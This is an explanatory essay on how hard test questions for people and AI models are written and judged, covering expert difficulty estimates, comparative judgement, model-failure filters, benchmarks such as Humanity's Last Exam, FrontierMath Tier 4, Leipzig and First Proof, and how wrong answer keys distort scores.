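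Judges also pay attention to the wrong features of a question. Sayın and Bulut compared experts' estimates with the results of 20,000 students on a Turkish high-school entrance exam. A question's length and readability influenced the experts' estimates but had no effect on its actual difficulty. An author who lengthens a question to make it harder may therefore convince other experts that it is harder, even though students find it no more difficult.

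Chance explains some of the differences between individuals. With only 25 questions, a judge whose true correlation is 0.5 could easily score anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.75. Among ten equally good judges with independent errors, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would be about as large as the one Güler and colleagues found. This may be why they saw no clear advantage for experts with higher degrees or for those who had taught the course. The expert who scored 0.71 may have been lucky, and the organisers of a new test couldn't know in advance which experts to trust.

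Feedback often improves judges' predictions. In one study that Sayın and Bulut review, on English reading questions in Israel, telling judges which features affected difficulty raised the correlation between predicted and actual difficulty from 0.24 to 0.82. In another study they review, feedback raised it from 0.48 to 0.65. The medical workshops had a smaller effect. Predictions agreed significantly with the results in one subject before the training and in four afterwards, but the correlation over all questions was 0.14, so the predictions explained about 2% of the variance. The workshop study also had no comparison group, so other differences between the two exams could explain the improvement.

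Judges can get feedback like this only if many students have already answered similar questions. The Israeli judges were learning about a familiar exam with many past results, but someone who invents a new type of question for the world's best mathematicians has no past results to learn from.

Combining several judges also helps, if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's estimates have a correlation of *r* with the real difficulties and *c* with every other judge's estimates. The correlation for the average of *k* judges is then

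$$r_k=r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

If each judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with actual difficulty (r) and 0.3 with any other judge's ratings (c), the average of ten judges' ratings has a correlation of 0.66 with actual difficulty, and adding judges can't raise it above 0.73. If c is 0.6 instead, ten judges reach only 0.50, and the limit is 0.52. Adding judges doesn't correct a mistake they all make, such as wrongly thinking that long questions are harder.

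Bejar's figures cast doubt on his view that enough extra raters could in principle reach the accuracy he wanted. In the final test, the reliability of the four developers' ratings was 0.95 on one set of 50 questions and 0.91 on the other. By the reasoning behind the formula, an unlimited number of similar raters would have increased the correlation with real difficulty by less than 5%. But the four developers had discussed each question first and looked at the same table of averages. Independent raters might have agreed less, so combining their ratings might have improved accuracy more.

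### Comparing questions instead of rating them

Judges may find it easier to say which of two questions is harder than to estimate what percentage of students will solve each one. Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, asked judges to rank SAT mathematics questions by difficulty, seven at a time, which gives 21 pairwise comparisons per ranking. The judges did reasonably well, and their background made little difference. In simulations, estimates based on relatively few comparisons correlated highly with the real difficulties.

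To turn such comparisons into a scale, researchers often use the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each question a number *b* and sets

$$P(\text{judge picks } i \text{ as harder than } j)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(b_i-b_j))}$$

If judges pick question A as harder than question B 73% of the time, A is one unit above B. The formula looks like the Rasch model, but a second question takes the place of the test taker, and *b* measures how hard a question seems to judges. Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, warns against using these numbers in place of Rasch difficulties, because judges may agree that a question is hard when students find it easy.

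Benton checked the method on 181 questions from six mathematics papers for the GCSE, an exam that most pupils in England take at 16. More than 5,000 candidates had taken each paper. The correlations between judged difficulty and students' marks ranged from 0.26 to 0.57 in absolute value. In most cases, the judges' comparisons were about as informative as the marks of a single randomly chosen student. The marks of five students were almost certain to be more informative.

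His results look even less impressive as prediction errors. Predictions of a question's average mark based on the comparisons would typically be off by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 22 for predicting the paper's average for every question.

These findings are less favourable than those of Attali and colleagues, but the questions and judges were different. The simulations probably show what comparisons can achieve when judges' errors mostly cancel out. If the judges share a mistaken idea of what makes mathematics hard, extra comparisons will make the results more precise without correcting that mistake.

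The correlation between judged and real difficulty also depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. Benton points out that adding some very easy sums to a test would increase the correlation without any improvement in judgement. Suppose a judge's estimates are typically off by 1.5 logits. If the real difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits, the correlation is 0.8. If the test contains only hard questions and the standard deviation is 0.7 logits, the same judge's correlation is only 0.42.

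Comparisons also can't show whether the whole test is too easy. Even if an author ranks four questions correctly, their difficulties could be 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 5, 6, 7 and 8. The author can find out which by including some questions of known difficulty in the comparisons. But when the test is for the very best takers, the author has no questions of known difficulty at the right level.

### Difficulty estimates from language models

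Test developers would like to replace human judges with language models, which can read thousands of questions cheaply, but early results were disappointing. In a 2024 competition to predict the difficulty of American medical licensing questions, the best entry had a typical error of 0.299 on the organisers' scale, only slightly better than the 0.311 from predicting the average difficulty for every question.

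Researchers who compared more than 20 language models in late 2025 found that larger models weren't reliably better at estimating what students find hard. The models' estimates tended to agree with each other more than with the students' results. Models that were good at answering the questions often gave worse estimates, even when the researchers told them to answer as a weaker student would. This resembles the curse of knowledge in people, though the cause may be different.

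A developer can instead train a model to predict difficulty, using questions that students have already answered. But this requires many responses to each question, and nobody has thousands of responses from leading researchers to research-level questions. A model trained on school exams would have to extrapolate far beyond its data, as a human judge would.

If the test takers are AI models, the author can run them on the question instead of predicting its difficulty. This takes minutes and needs no volunteers. Researchers can also estimate difficulty from contests in which models set problems for each other. But a few model runs may provide less information about difficulty than answers from the same number of students, because models often fail on the same questions. If every available model fails, the runs give no estimate.

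### Easy for people, hard for models

How hard a question is for people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Bercovich (2026) bases his advice in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* on his work as a contributor and reviewer for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that AI models carry out by typing commands into a computer. A model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days. But an interactive program that people find straightforward can stop a model completely. For example, GPT-5 sometimes opened a file in the text editor nano and then couldn't work out how to use the editor.

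The rules for the benchmark's third version define difficulty by what human experts find hard, and exclude any task that an average undergraduate could finish in a few days. Bercovich considers this a reasonable starting point but recommends also testing tasks on models, because tasks thought to be hard often turn out to be easy, or the reverse.

Such reversals break the Rasch model's assumption that one difficulty scale fits every test taker. An analyst can still fit separate scales to people and models, but then a question's difficulty on the human scale, or the time an expert needs to answer it, doesn't determine how hard it is for models.

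Authors can write questions that are hard for models by looking for things that people do easily and models do badly. It's also easy to make models fail in ways that are weak evidence about their ability. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) describes authors who start with a task that a model can solve and then delete necessary information from the instructions until it fails. Authors can also demand a complicated output format, so that a stray dollar sign gets a correct solution marked wrong.

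Task authors may not notice that a task leaves out necessary information, because they already know the answer. Bercovich compares such a task to a simple-looking cipher that only its inventor can read. He suggests adding the disputed fact to the instructions and running the task again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was only testing whether the model knew that fact. He also recommends asking authors to say in advance which step should be hard, then checking whether models fail there.

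He gives one of his own tasks as an example of a hard task with short instructions. The model had to install Windows XP inside a virtual machine and leave it running at the login screen. This required rebuilding the installation disc with a file containing a response to every prompt the installer might show. If one response was missing, the installer would stop until someone clicked the mouse. The task was left out of the benchmark because it took too long to run.

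Bercovich also wants every task to have a reviewer who could solve it. Taken strictly, this rule would exclude any task that no available reviewer could solve. It is less restrictive if the reviewer can spend a week on a task that the model has to finish in two hours.

### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are the best-known attempt to write tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. The researcher François Chollet published the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, and its o3 model reached 76% at the end of that year. By 2026 the best models scored about 98%.

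ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. According to the foundation, people can solve all of the games, while the best model at release scored 0.50%. This doesn't mean that each person can solve all of them. In ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, at least two people had solved each puzzle, but the average participant solved only about 60%.

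The gap closed quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. Since the model was the same, much of the remaining difficulty seems to have come from how it kept track of the game.

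These benchmarks show that people can write questions that the best AI models get wrong but other people can solve. The answer key is much easier to get right when people can solve the questions and check each other's work. Question writers have also found a new weakness each time models caught up. Testing whether models still lack some ordinary human skill can be useful for as long as such weaknesses exist.

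But the method is unlikely to give a lasting supply of hard questions. The first ARC-AGI benchmark stayed hard for about five years, whereas scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months. Three versions are too few to establish a trend, and developers may have worked harder on the later ones. Even so, publishing a weakness gives developers a clear target, and they can sometimes fix the weakness by changing the software around the model.

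However fast models improve, a test on which ordinary people can solve every question can't distinguish between models above the human level. Comparing such models requires questions that most people fail, and human judges are least able to estimate the difficulty of those questions.

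## What happened when experts tried to write questions AI models would fail

Authors judge difficulty poorly, so organisers of very hard tests for AI usually try each question on several models before accepting it. Experts have written several tests this way since 2024, and later scores show how long their questions stayed hard.

### How a model-failure filter works

The Leipzig workshop used a typical model-failure filter. Stump and colleagues describe the steps:

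1. A contributor enters a question and its answer.
2. Two AI models check that the question follows the submission guidelines.
3. Five models attempt the question once each, without seeing the answer.
4. Two models act as judges and compare each attempt with the contributor's answer.
5. If four or five attempts are correct, the contributor has to revise the question or drop it. Otherwise the contributor can go on to write out a full solution.

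Some organisers set a stricter threshold. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, required every model to fail, but allowed one model to answer a multiple-choice question correctly in case it had guessed.

This kind of filter depends partly on luck, because a model can fail a question once and solve it the next time. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 draft questions. If it gets one attempt at each, it will fail about 50, and the filter will keep those. If the same model then tries those 50 again, it will solve about 25. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, makes scores on a filtered test rise after the filtering, even if no model has improved.

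Authors can also resubmit. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails at least once in k attempts is

$$1-p^k.$$

If the models have a 50% chance of failing a question each time it is submitted, and the attempts are independent, the chance that they fail at least once in three submissions is 88%. An author who makes small changes until the models fail may therefore end up with a question that is no harder than the first draft.

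Researchers used this method before today's chatbots existed. For *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Nie and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write statements that a language model would misclassify. Each worker received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradicts the passage", and wrote a statement to match. The worker saw immediately whether the model got it wrong, and other workers then checked the statement. The researchers ran three rounds and trained the later models on statements from earlier rounds. In *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo and colleagues used a similar method to collect reading comprehension questions, with three increasingly strong models. Ordinary readers could still answer most of these questions. Once models were about as good at reading as the crowdworkers, organisers who wanted harder questions had to recruit specialists.

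### Prizes for questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam was the largest such effort. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them researchers and academics. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. AI models failed about 13,000 of these questions, and the organisers kept 2,500 after expert review and later corrections.

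About 19% of attempts produced a question the models failed, and fewer than 4% produced one that ended up in the test. Each revision of a question may count as a separate attempt, so these figures understate how often authors eventually succeeded.

When the organisers released the test in January 2025, the best models scored below 10%. This was partly because some of them had been used to filter out questions that models could answer. They still scored above zero, partly because a model that fails a question once sometimes gets it right on a second attempt. But DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the filter, also scored below 10% on the questions without images, so the questions were not hard only for the models used in the filter.

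By April 2026 the scores were much higher. Anthropic reported 56.8% for Claude Mythos Preview without tools and 64.7% with tools such as web search, and newer models have probably done better.

The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. These prizes add up to $500,000, or $200 for each question in the final set. Many contributors received no money, so the cost of their time was higher than this.

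The research institute Epoch AI paid much more per question for Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath benchmark. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote 50 problems, each meant to resemble a short research project but with an answer a computer could check. In May 2025, Epoch invited about 30 mathematicians to a weekend meeting in Berkeley and offered $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. The group produced ten such problems. If everyone worked for two days, each one took about six person-days, not counting earlier preparation.

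In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on Tier 4. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had removed or revised some problems after an audit found errors. Still, the corrections can explain only part of a rise of more than 90 percentage points. Related sets, such as *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), consist of problems that nobody had solved.

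*Soohak* (Son and colleagues, 2026) is larger than Tier 4, with over 400 problems that more than 60 mathematicians wrote from scratch. The best model in the original evaluation scored about 30% on the harder part. Its authors include at least three people who also wrote questions in Leipzig, including Christian Stump, who led that project, so results from the Soohak and Leipzig sets are not fully independent evidence about what mathematicians in general can write.

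### A hundred questions in Leipzig

The Leipzig organisers paid no prizes. The 49 mathematicians wrote their 100 questions between 1 April and 15 May 2026, mostly during a three-day workshop that 35 of them attended. They could chat with the AI models that would later attempt their questions. Many kept revising a question after seeing the models' replies, even when it had already passed the filter.

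The organisers then tested models on the questions in four stages. In the table below, "correct attempts" is the share of the best model's attempts that were correct.

| Stage (2026) | Models | Attempts per question | Questions the best model solved | Its correct attempts | Questions never solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (May 13) | 10 | 1 | 44 | 44% | 41 |
| 2 (May 22) | 3 | 20 | 75 | 52% | 16 |
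| 3 (June 2) | 2 | 3 | 88 | 79% | 2 |
| 4 (September 28) | 7, in 9 configurations | 1 | 91 | 91% | 1 |

The number of unsolved questions fell from 41 to 1, but more than half of that drop happened without any new model. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had all taken part in the first stage. In the second, each tried every question 20 times, and together they solved 25 of the 41 unsolved questions. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once, but it solved 19 of those in three or fewer of its 20 attempts.

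The average score on a single attempt also rose between these two stages, from 44% to 52% for GPT-5.5, from 15% to 20% for Gemini and from 13% to 15% for Claude. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, because the organisers had used the first attempts to choose which questions to accept. Differences in settings may also have contributed, since an outside company, Surge AI, ran the second stage.

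The third stage used slower, more powerful versions of two models: GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think. GPT-5.5 Pro could search the web and run code, which the models in the first stage could not do. When it gave no answer, the organisers ran it again. They did not do this for Deep Think, which left between 14 and 19 questions unanswered in each run.

By the fourth stage, newer models were available, and nearly all had web search and a code interpreter. The questions had also been public since June, and some of the contributors' papers had since come out. Stump and colleagues therefore warn that later models may do better for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, and they prefer to report all four dated results instead of a single score.

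Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer to isolating the models' progress. GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions in the first stage, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 in September without a code interpreter. Both attempted each question once at the same effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol could search the web, so the gain of 24 may overstate its improvement in mathematics.

Older models given more attempts sometimes solved questions that newer models failed in one attempt. Four of the questions were not solved by any configuration in September, but weaker models had solved two of them in the second stage, when they had 20 attempts.

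The organisers conclude that exercise-style questions based on public research have "reached their limits" for the best models, but remain informative for the others. The September results support this. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91 questions, 87 of which were the same. GPT-6 Astra's Pro mode, which is meant to be stronger, solved only 88. Scores still differed clearly among lower-scoring models. Claude Opus 5 solved 75 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 41, although Gemini gave no answer to another 41.

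But the conclusion is limited to questions written quickly and accepted by a lenient filter. At the workshop, 35 people worked for three days, or roughly one person-day per question, which is a sixth of the time spent per successful problem in Berkeley. The filter also accepted 27 questions that GPT-5.5, the strongest model, got right on all 20 attempts, because at least two weaker models had failed them. A stricter filter and a month of work per question might have produced a harder test.

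After the workshop, an AI-assisted review flagged 16 possible mistakes. In response, contributors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three. The scores in the table reflect these changes and the four late corrections to answers mentioned earlier.

### Problems from unpublished research

The Leipzig rules excluded results from unpublished research, but First Proof, a project led by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors encountered in their own work and have solved but not yet published. A model has to write a proof, which people then have to read.

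In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released a first set of ten problems, which *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes as questions that arose naturally in their research. The organisers had already tried them on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts read them.

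Anyone could then work on the problems for a week. OpenAI first said at least five of its proofs were probably correct, and later six, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI acknowledges that for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts. The organisers did not grade the proofs, so there is no official score for this first batch.

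The First Proof organisers were stricter in their second round than in their first. They asked contributors for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). In late April, the contributors gave each candidate problem to several models for up to 30 minutes. None of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final test. The organisers dropped two other candidates after the models found that the answers followed quickly from published results.

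About five weeks later, the organisers gave four AI systems 24 hours to work on the problems. Thirty referees then graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received an acceptable proof from at least one system.

Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that GPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four or five problems. ProofCouncil, a harness that mainly used the same model but had several models check and discuss the work, solved six or seven. The counts are uncertain because a few proofs were borderline between needing minor and major repairs. ProofCouncil's run cost about $3,200, and GPT-5.5 Pro's cost $117.

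The April filter had included GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.5 Pro, which was not available with the privacy settings the organisers required. A problem could therefore pass the filter even if a stronger version of the same model, with more time, would have solved it on the day.

The contributors had also estimated how hard their problems were, but the time people needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether AI systems could solve it. Larry Guth spent about two weeks at a third of his working time, or three to four full days, on his problem in metric geometry, and no system made substantial progress on it. Three mathematicians needed four to five weeks for a problem about random processes, but one system solved it by a new method that impressed the referees.

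Richard Schwartz adapted his problem from his own famous result about paper Möbius bands, changing the setting so that a model could not simply cite his theorem. He expected a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof to solve the new problem fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't know it might need years. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting the earlier proof, and some copied the labels in his diagrams without crediting him. His problem resembles the variations on known olympiad problems discussed earlier.

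Nature reported that the models in this batch did not solve problems as well as top mathematicians, but nobody tested that directly. Each contributor had solved one problem, in their own field and with no deadline, and no mathematician attempted all ten in 24 hours.

First Proof (2026) released the results of the third batch on 14 October. The organisers had raised the limit on proof length to 12 pages and tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, again for 24 hours each. They also introduced negative scores, so a wrong proof scored lower than no proof.

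ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, each two more than the corresponding system solved in June. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Costs fell to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the other systems' scores from the organisers' report. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four problems. Anthropic's Siege solved three and submitted nothing for five. Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

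A gain of two problems is weak evidence of progress. If a system's true success rate were 80% in both batches, it would still solve at least two more problems in the second about 20% of the time by chance. The problems were also different, and nobody knows whether the October batch was harder or easier than the June batch.

| Test | When written | Authors | Main writing rule | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
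| Humanity's Last Exam | Mostly autumn 2024 | Nearly 1,000 contributors in many fields | Every model in the filter must fail, with one exception allowed for multiple choice | Below 10% in January 2025; 64.7% with tools in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | By July 2025 | Professors and postdoctoral researchers | A research-level problem with an answer that a computer can check | About 5% in July 2025; 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026 |
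| Soohak | By May 2026 | More than 60 mathematicians | New problems written from scratch | About 30% on the harder part |
| Leipzig | April–May 2026 | 49 mathematicians | Based on public research; at most three of five models correct | 44% in May 2026; 91% in September 2026 |
| First Proof, first batch | By February 2026 | 11 mathematicians | Solved but unpublished; proof of at most 5 pages | 2 of 10 in the organisers' own trial |
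| First Proof, second batch | March–May 2026 | 17 mathematicians | Solved but unpublished; proof of at most 8 pages; models failed in a short trial | 6 or 7 of 10 in June 2026 |
| First Proof, third batch | August–September 2026 | Mathematicians in several fields | Solved but unpublished; proof of at most 12 pages | 9 of 10 in October 2026 |

### Did the authors reach their limit, or did the models improve?

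Models now solve most of these questions. The experts may have reached the limit of what they could write, or they may have written very hard questions that later models learned to solve. If the experts had reached their limit, the best models at the time should have solved most of the questions almost immediately. If the models improved, the questions should have been hard at first and become easier over the following months.

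FrontierMath Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam fit the second explanation. The best models scored below 10% when each test came out, and scores took more than a year to reach 97.6% on one and over 60% on the other. In 2025, mathematicians could write closed-ended questions that were too hard for every available model.

The Leipzig questions fit the first explanation better. Less than three weeks after the contributors finished writing, models from the same spring had together solved 98 of the 100 questions. The initial count of 41 unsolved questions therefore overstated how many were beyond the AI of the day. Similarly, systems built on that spring's models solved seven of the ten problems in the second batch of First Proof within weeks of the filter.

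These results suggest that experts' lead over the best AI systems shrank a great deal between 2025 and 2026. Much of that change must be due to better models, because there is no reason to think mathematicians became worse at writing questions. But the question writers also worked under different conditions. A mathematician who has three unpaid days and isn't allowed to use unpublished results will probably write easier questions than one who can earn $7,500 for a single problem.

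A cleaner test would use the same model on each set of questions. If that model solved many more of the Leipzig questions than of the original Tier 4 problems, the Leipzig questions would be easier. First Proof doesn't yet allow this comparison, because both the problems and the models changed between batches. Its organisers could run GPT-5.5 Pro on the October problems, which would show how much of the rise from five to seven came from the newer model.

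The results also don't show that experts have run out of hard problems. Mathematicians may know many that today's models couldn't solve, but whose answers no organiser could grade in a reasonable time. First Proof excludes anything whose known proof is longer than 12 pages, partly because referees have to check the answers, and most major theorems need far longer proofs. Leipzig needed answers that were unique and hard to guess.

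### Is expert judgment the scarce input?

Esposito and Zhang argue that expert judgment is the main constraint on making hard tests. In their view, only about 1% of professionals in a field can write questions that distinguish between the best models, because this takes deep knowledge, a feel for how models fail, and skill in designing questions. Ten thousand less expert writers would mostly produce more easy or medium questions. As models improve, each replacement question would need a rarer author and cost more.

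To support their assumption that the cost rises ever faster with difficulty, they use pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI. On average, this work paid 15 to 25% more per hour than the professionals' main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50% for those with the hardest tasks and the scarcest qualifications, and almost nothing for those with routine tasks.

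The data show that companies pay extra for scarce expertise, but they don't show what a hard test question costs. They give hourly rates for training and evaluation work in general, and the cost of a question also depends on how many hours it takes. The increase in rates is modest: a specialist who normally earns $100 an hour would get $135 to $150 for the hardest work. If hard questions become much more expensive, it will mostly be because authors need more hours or discard more drafts. The data also come from a company that sells expert labour and would benefit if customers believed such labour was scarce.

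The history of Tier 4 supports part of the argument. Epoch found excellent authors and paid them well, and their problems distinguished between the best models for about a year. Epoch then needed new problems, as Esposito and Zhang's model predicts. But Esposito and Zhang also assume that someone can always write a question at the level of the best AI if the pay is high enough. Leipzig raises doubts about this but can't settle it, because nobody there was paid and few people had much time.

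Experts' time for checking answers already seems scarce. Collecting problems for First Proof takes fairly little effort, because contributors have already solved them during their own research, but grading is harder to organise. In June, 30 referees met for two days to assess 39 proofs, or about one and a half person-days per proof. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Mohammed Abouzaid, another organiser, told Harvard FAS that a main finding was how hard the solutions are to check.

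AI proofs are hard to check partly because of the way models write. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues found that the proofs often spelled out routine steps in detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. A referee can't skim such a proof, because the gap may be in the sentence that looks least important. In October, GPT-6 Astra wrote its ten proofs for $36, and 30 mathematicians again spent two days grading the systems' work.

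## How wrong answer keys limit hard tests

Checking an answer key can take experts as long as grading a proof, and most organisers of large tests have had little expert time available. First Proof's referees spent about one and a half person-days on each proof. At that rate, one person would need about 17 years to check the 2,500 answer keys of Humanity's Last Exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Auditors did later solve a sample of the questions.

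### Why a second opinion helps less on hard questions

Hard questions tend to have long solutions, which give the author more chances to make a mistake. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, a ten-step solution goes wrong about 10% of the time and a fifty-step solution about 40%. Few people can catch the mistake. For a question in modular representation theory, the only people qualified to check the answer may be a handful of the author's colleagues.

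A second solver also provides less information as questions get harder. Suppose an author's keys to easy questions are right 99% of the time, and a checker who has not seen them is right 95% of the time. If the two never make the same mistake, they disagree on about 6% of questions. A disagreement raises the chance that the key is wrong from 1% to 17%, so it is worth investigating.

On hard questions, the author might be right 90% of the time and the checker only 30%. They would then disagree on 73% of questions, and a disagreement would raise the chance that the key is wrong only from 10% to 14%. The organiser learns very little from a disagreement, because this checker would usually disagree with a correct key too.

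### What wrong keys do to scores

Let *e* be the share of keys that are wrong, *a* the solver's true accuracy, and *m* the chance that the solver's answer matches a wrong key. The expected score is then

$$S=(1-e)\,a+e\,m.$$

If answers are hard to guess, *m* is close to zero and a perfect solver scores about 1 − *e*. With 10% of keys wrong, solvers with true accuracies of 92% and 98% score about 83% and 88%.

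Everyone fails the questions with wrong keys, so the two solvers keep their ranking and the gap between them shrinks only from 6 points to 5.4. But a reader who sees the stronger solver's score of 88% may think it still has a lot to learn, when no honest solver could expect more than 90%.

The distortion is greater on the Rasch scale. If all the questions are equally difficult, the two solvers' true accuracies put them 1.45 logits apart. An analyst who trusts the recorded scores would calculate a gap of 0.44 logits, less than a third of the true gap.

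Organisers rarely know *e* precisely, so they can't correct the scores by dividing by 1 − *e*. If *e* might be anywhere from 5% to 15%, a score of 85% could mean a true accuracy of anywhere from 89% to 100%.

Wrong answers in the key can also change the ranking if some solvers give the same wrong answers. A model might do this because it shares a common misconception with the question's author, or because its training data includes the leaked key. If 10% of the key is wrong, a model that has memorised it scores 100% and ranks above a perfect solver, which scores 90%.

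### How a model-failure filter concentrates errors

Accepting only questions that models fail makes the problem worse, because a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. If 5% of 1,000 submitted questions had wrong keys, and models failed all of these and 20% of the others, the filter would accept 50 questions with wrong keys and 190 with correct ones. About 21% of the accepted questions would have wrong keys, about four times the original share.

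In general, if the models fail a share *h* of the sound questions, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

$$e'=\frac{e}{e+(1-e)\,h}.$$

As models improve, *h* falls and the errors become more concentrated, even if authors are as careful as before.

| Share of sound questions that the models fail | Accepted questions with wrong keys, if 5% of submissions have them |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
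| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 84% |

The calculation assumes that no one catches any mistakes. If reviewers in the 20% case remove six in ten of the wrong questions and none of the sound ones, the final share of wrong questions falls from 21% to under 10%. A filter can also help authors find their own mistakes if it shows them the models' answers and they check their work when those answers differ from their own. Authors who are paid for each question the models fail have less reason to check.

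The same arithmetic applies to a finished test. Suppose five of its 100 questions have wrong keys, and a model solves 98% of the sound ones. The model gets about two sound questions wrong and is marked wrong on all five of the others, so more than 70% of its apparent failures are mistakes in the key. When models score close to 100%, an organiser should therefore be most suspicious of the questions they still miss.

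### What the audits found

Reviewers have found many errors in well-known benchmarks, but their percentages count different things.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Share with a problem | What counted as a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, outside review (2025) | 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions | About 29% | Published research contradicts the answer |
| Humanity's Last Exam, organisers' audits | A sample of 200 questions in each of two main rounds | 15.4% (final estimate) | Experts disagree with the answer |
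| FrontierMath (2026) | All 350 problems | 42% | Any error that led to a correction or removal |
| SWE-bench Verified (2026) | 138 tasks that models often failed | At least 59.4% | The tests reject correct solutions |

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for scientific research, did the outside review of Humanity's Last Exam. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, FutureHouse's literature-search agent, Crow, and some independent experts compared the official answers with published research. They found that the literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29% and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

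The 321 questions make up about 13% of the benchmark, so the review found contradictions in roughly 4% of the whole test. Its findings don't apply to the mathematics questions. Such disputes may be unusually common in chemistry and biology, because published papers can be wrong and an answer may be correct only under certain laboratory conditions.

The organisers, Phan and colleagues, replied with their own estimate. After two main rounds of auditing, each on a sample of 200 questions, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. In biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count against a question. The counting rule may therefore explain much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%.

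Marking an answer as wrong whenever one expert objects produces many false alarms. If three experts each independently reject 5% of correct answers, at least one will object to 14% of correct answers, but a majority will object to fewer than 1%. But a majority can also outvote the only expert who noticed a subtle mistake. Neither rule measures the true error rate, though even the organisers' lower figure implies that a perfect solver would score only about 85%.

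Question writers didn't have to be careless to produce an error rate this high. Only about 19% of submission attempts defeated the models. If later reviewers removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate, wrong keys in fewer than 3% of all attempts would be enough to give 15.4% of the remaining questions wrong keys. Ríos also blames the selection rule for the errors.

Specialists wrote FrontierMath's problems, and other mathematicians reviewed them. Even so, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by 11 May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. A month later it released a second version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

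Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier (38%), and 128 of the 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%). The rate of errors found did not rise with difficulty, but the difference is well within chance, and errors in the hardest problems may be the hardest to find. The people who wrote the Tier 4 problems may also have taken more care over each one. Epoch did remove a larger share of the Tier 4 problems (14%, compared with fewer than 2% of the others), perhaps because a faulty research-level problem is harder to repair.

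Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, but correcting wrong keys also raises scores. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a marketing company, reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to 72.5%, and attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems. It also reports that the ranking of models barely changed, as one would expect if every model had failed the same faulty problems.

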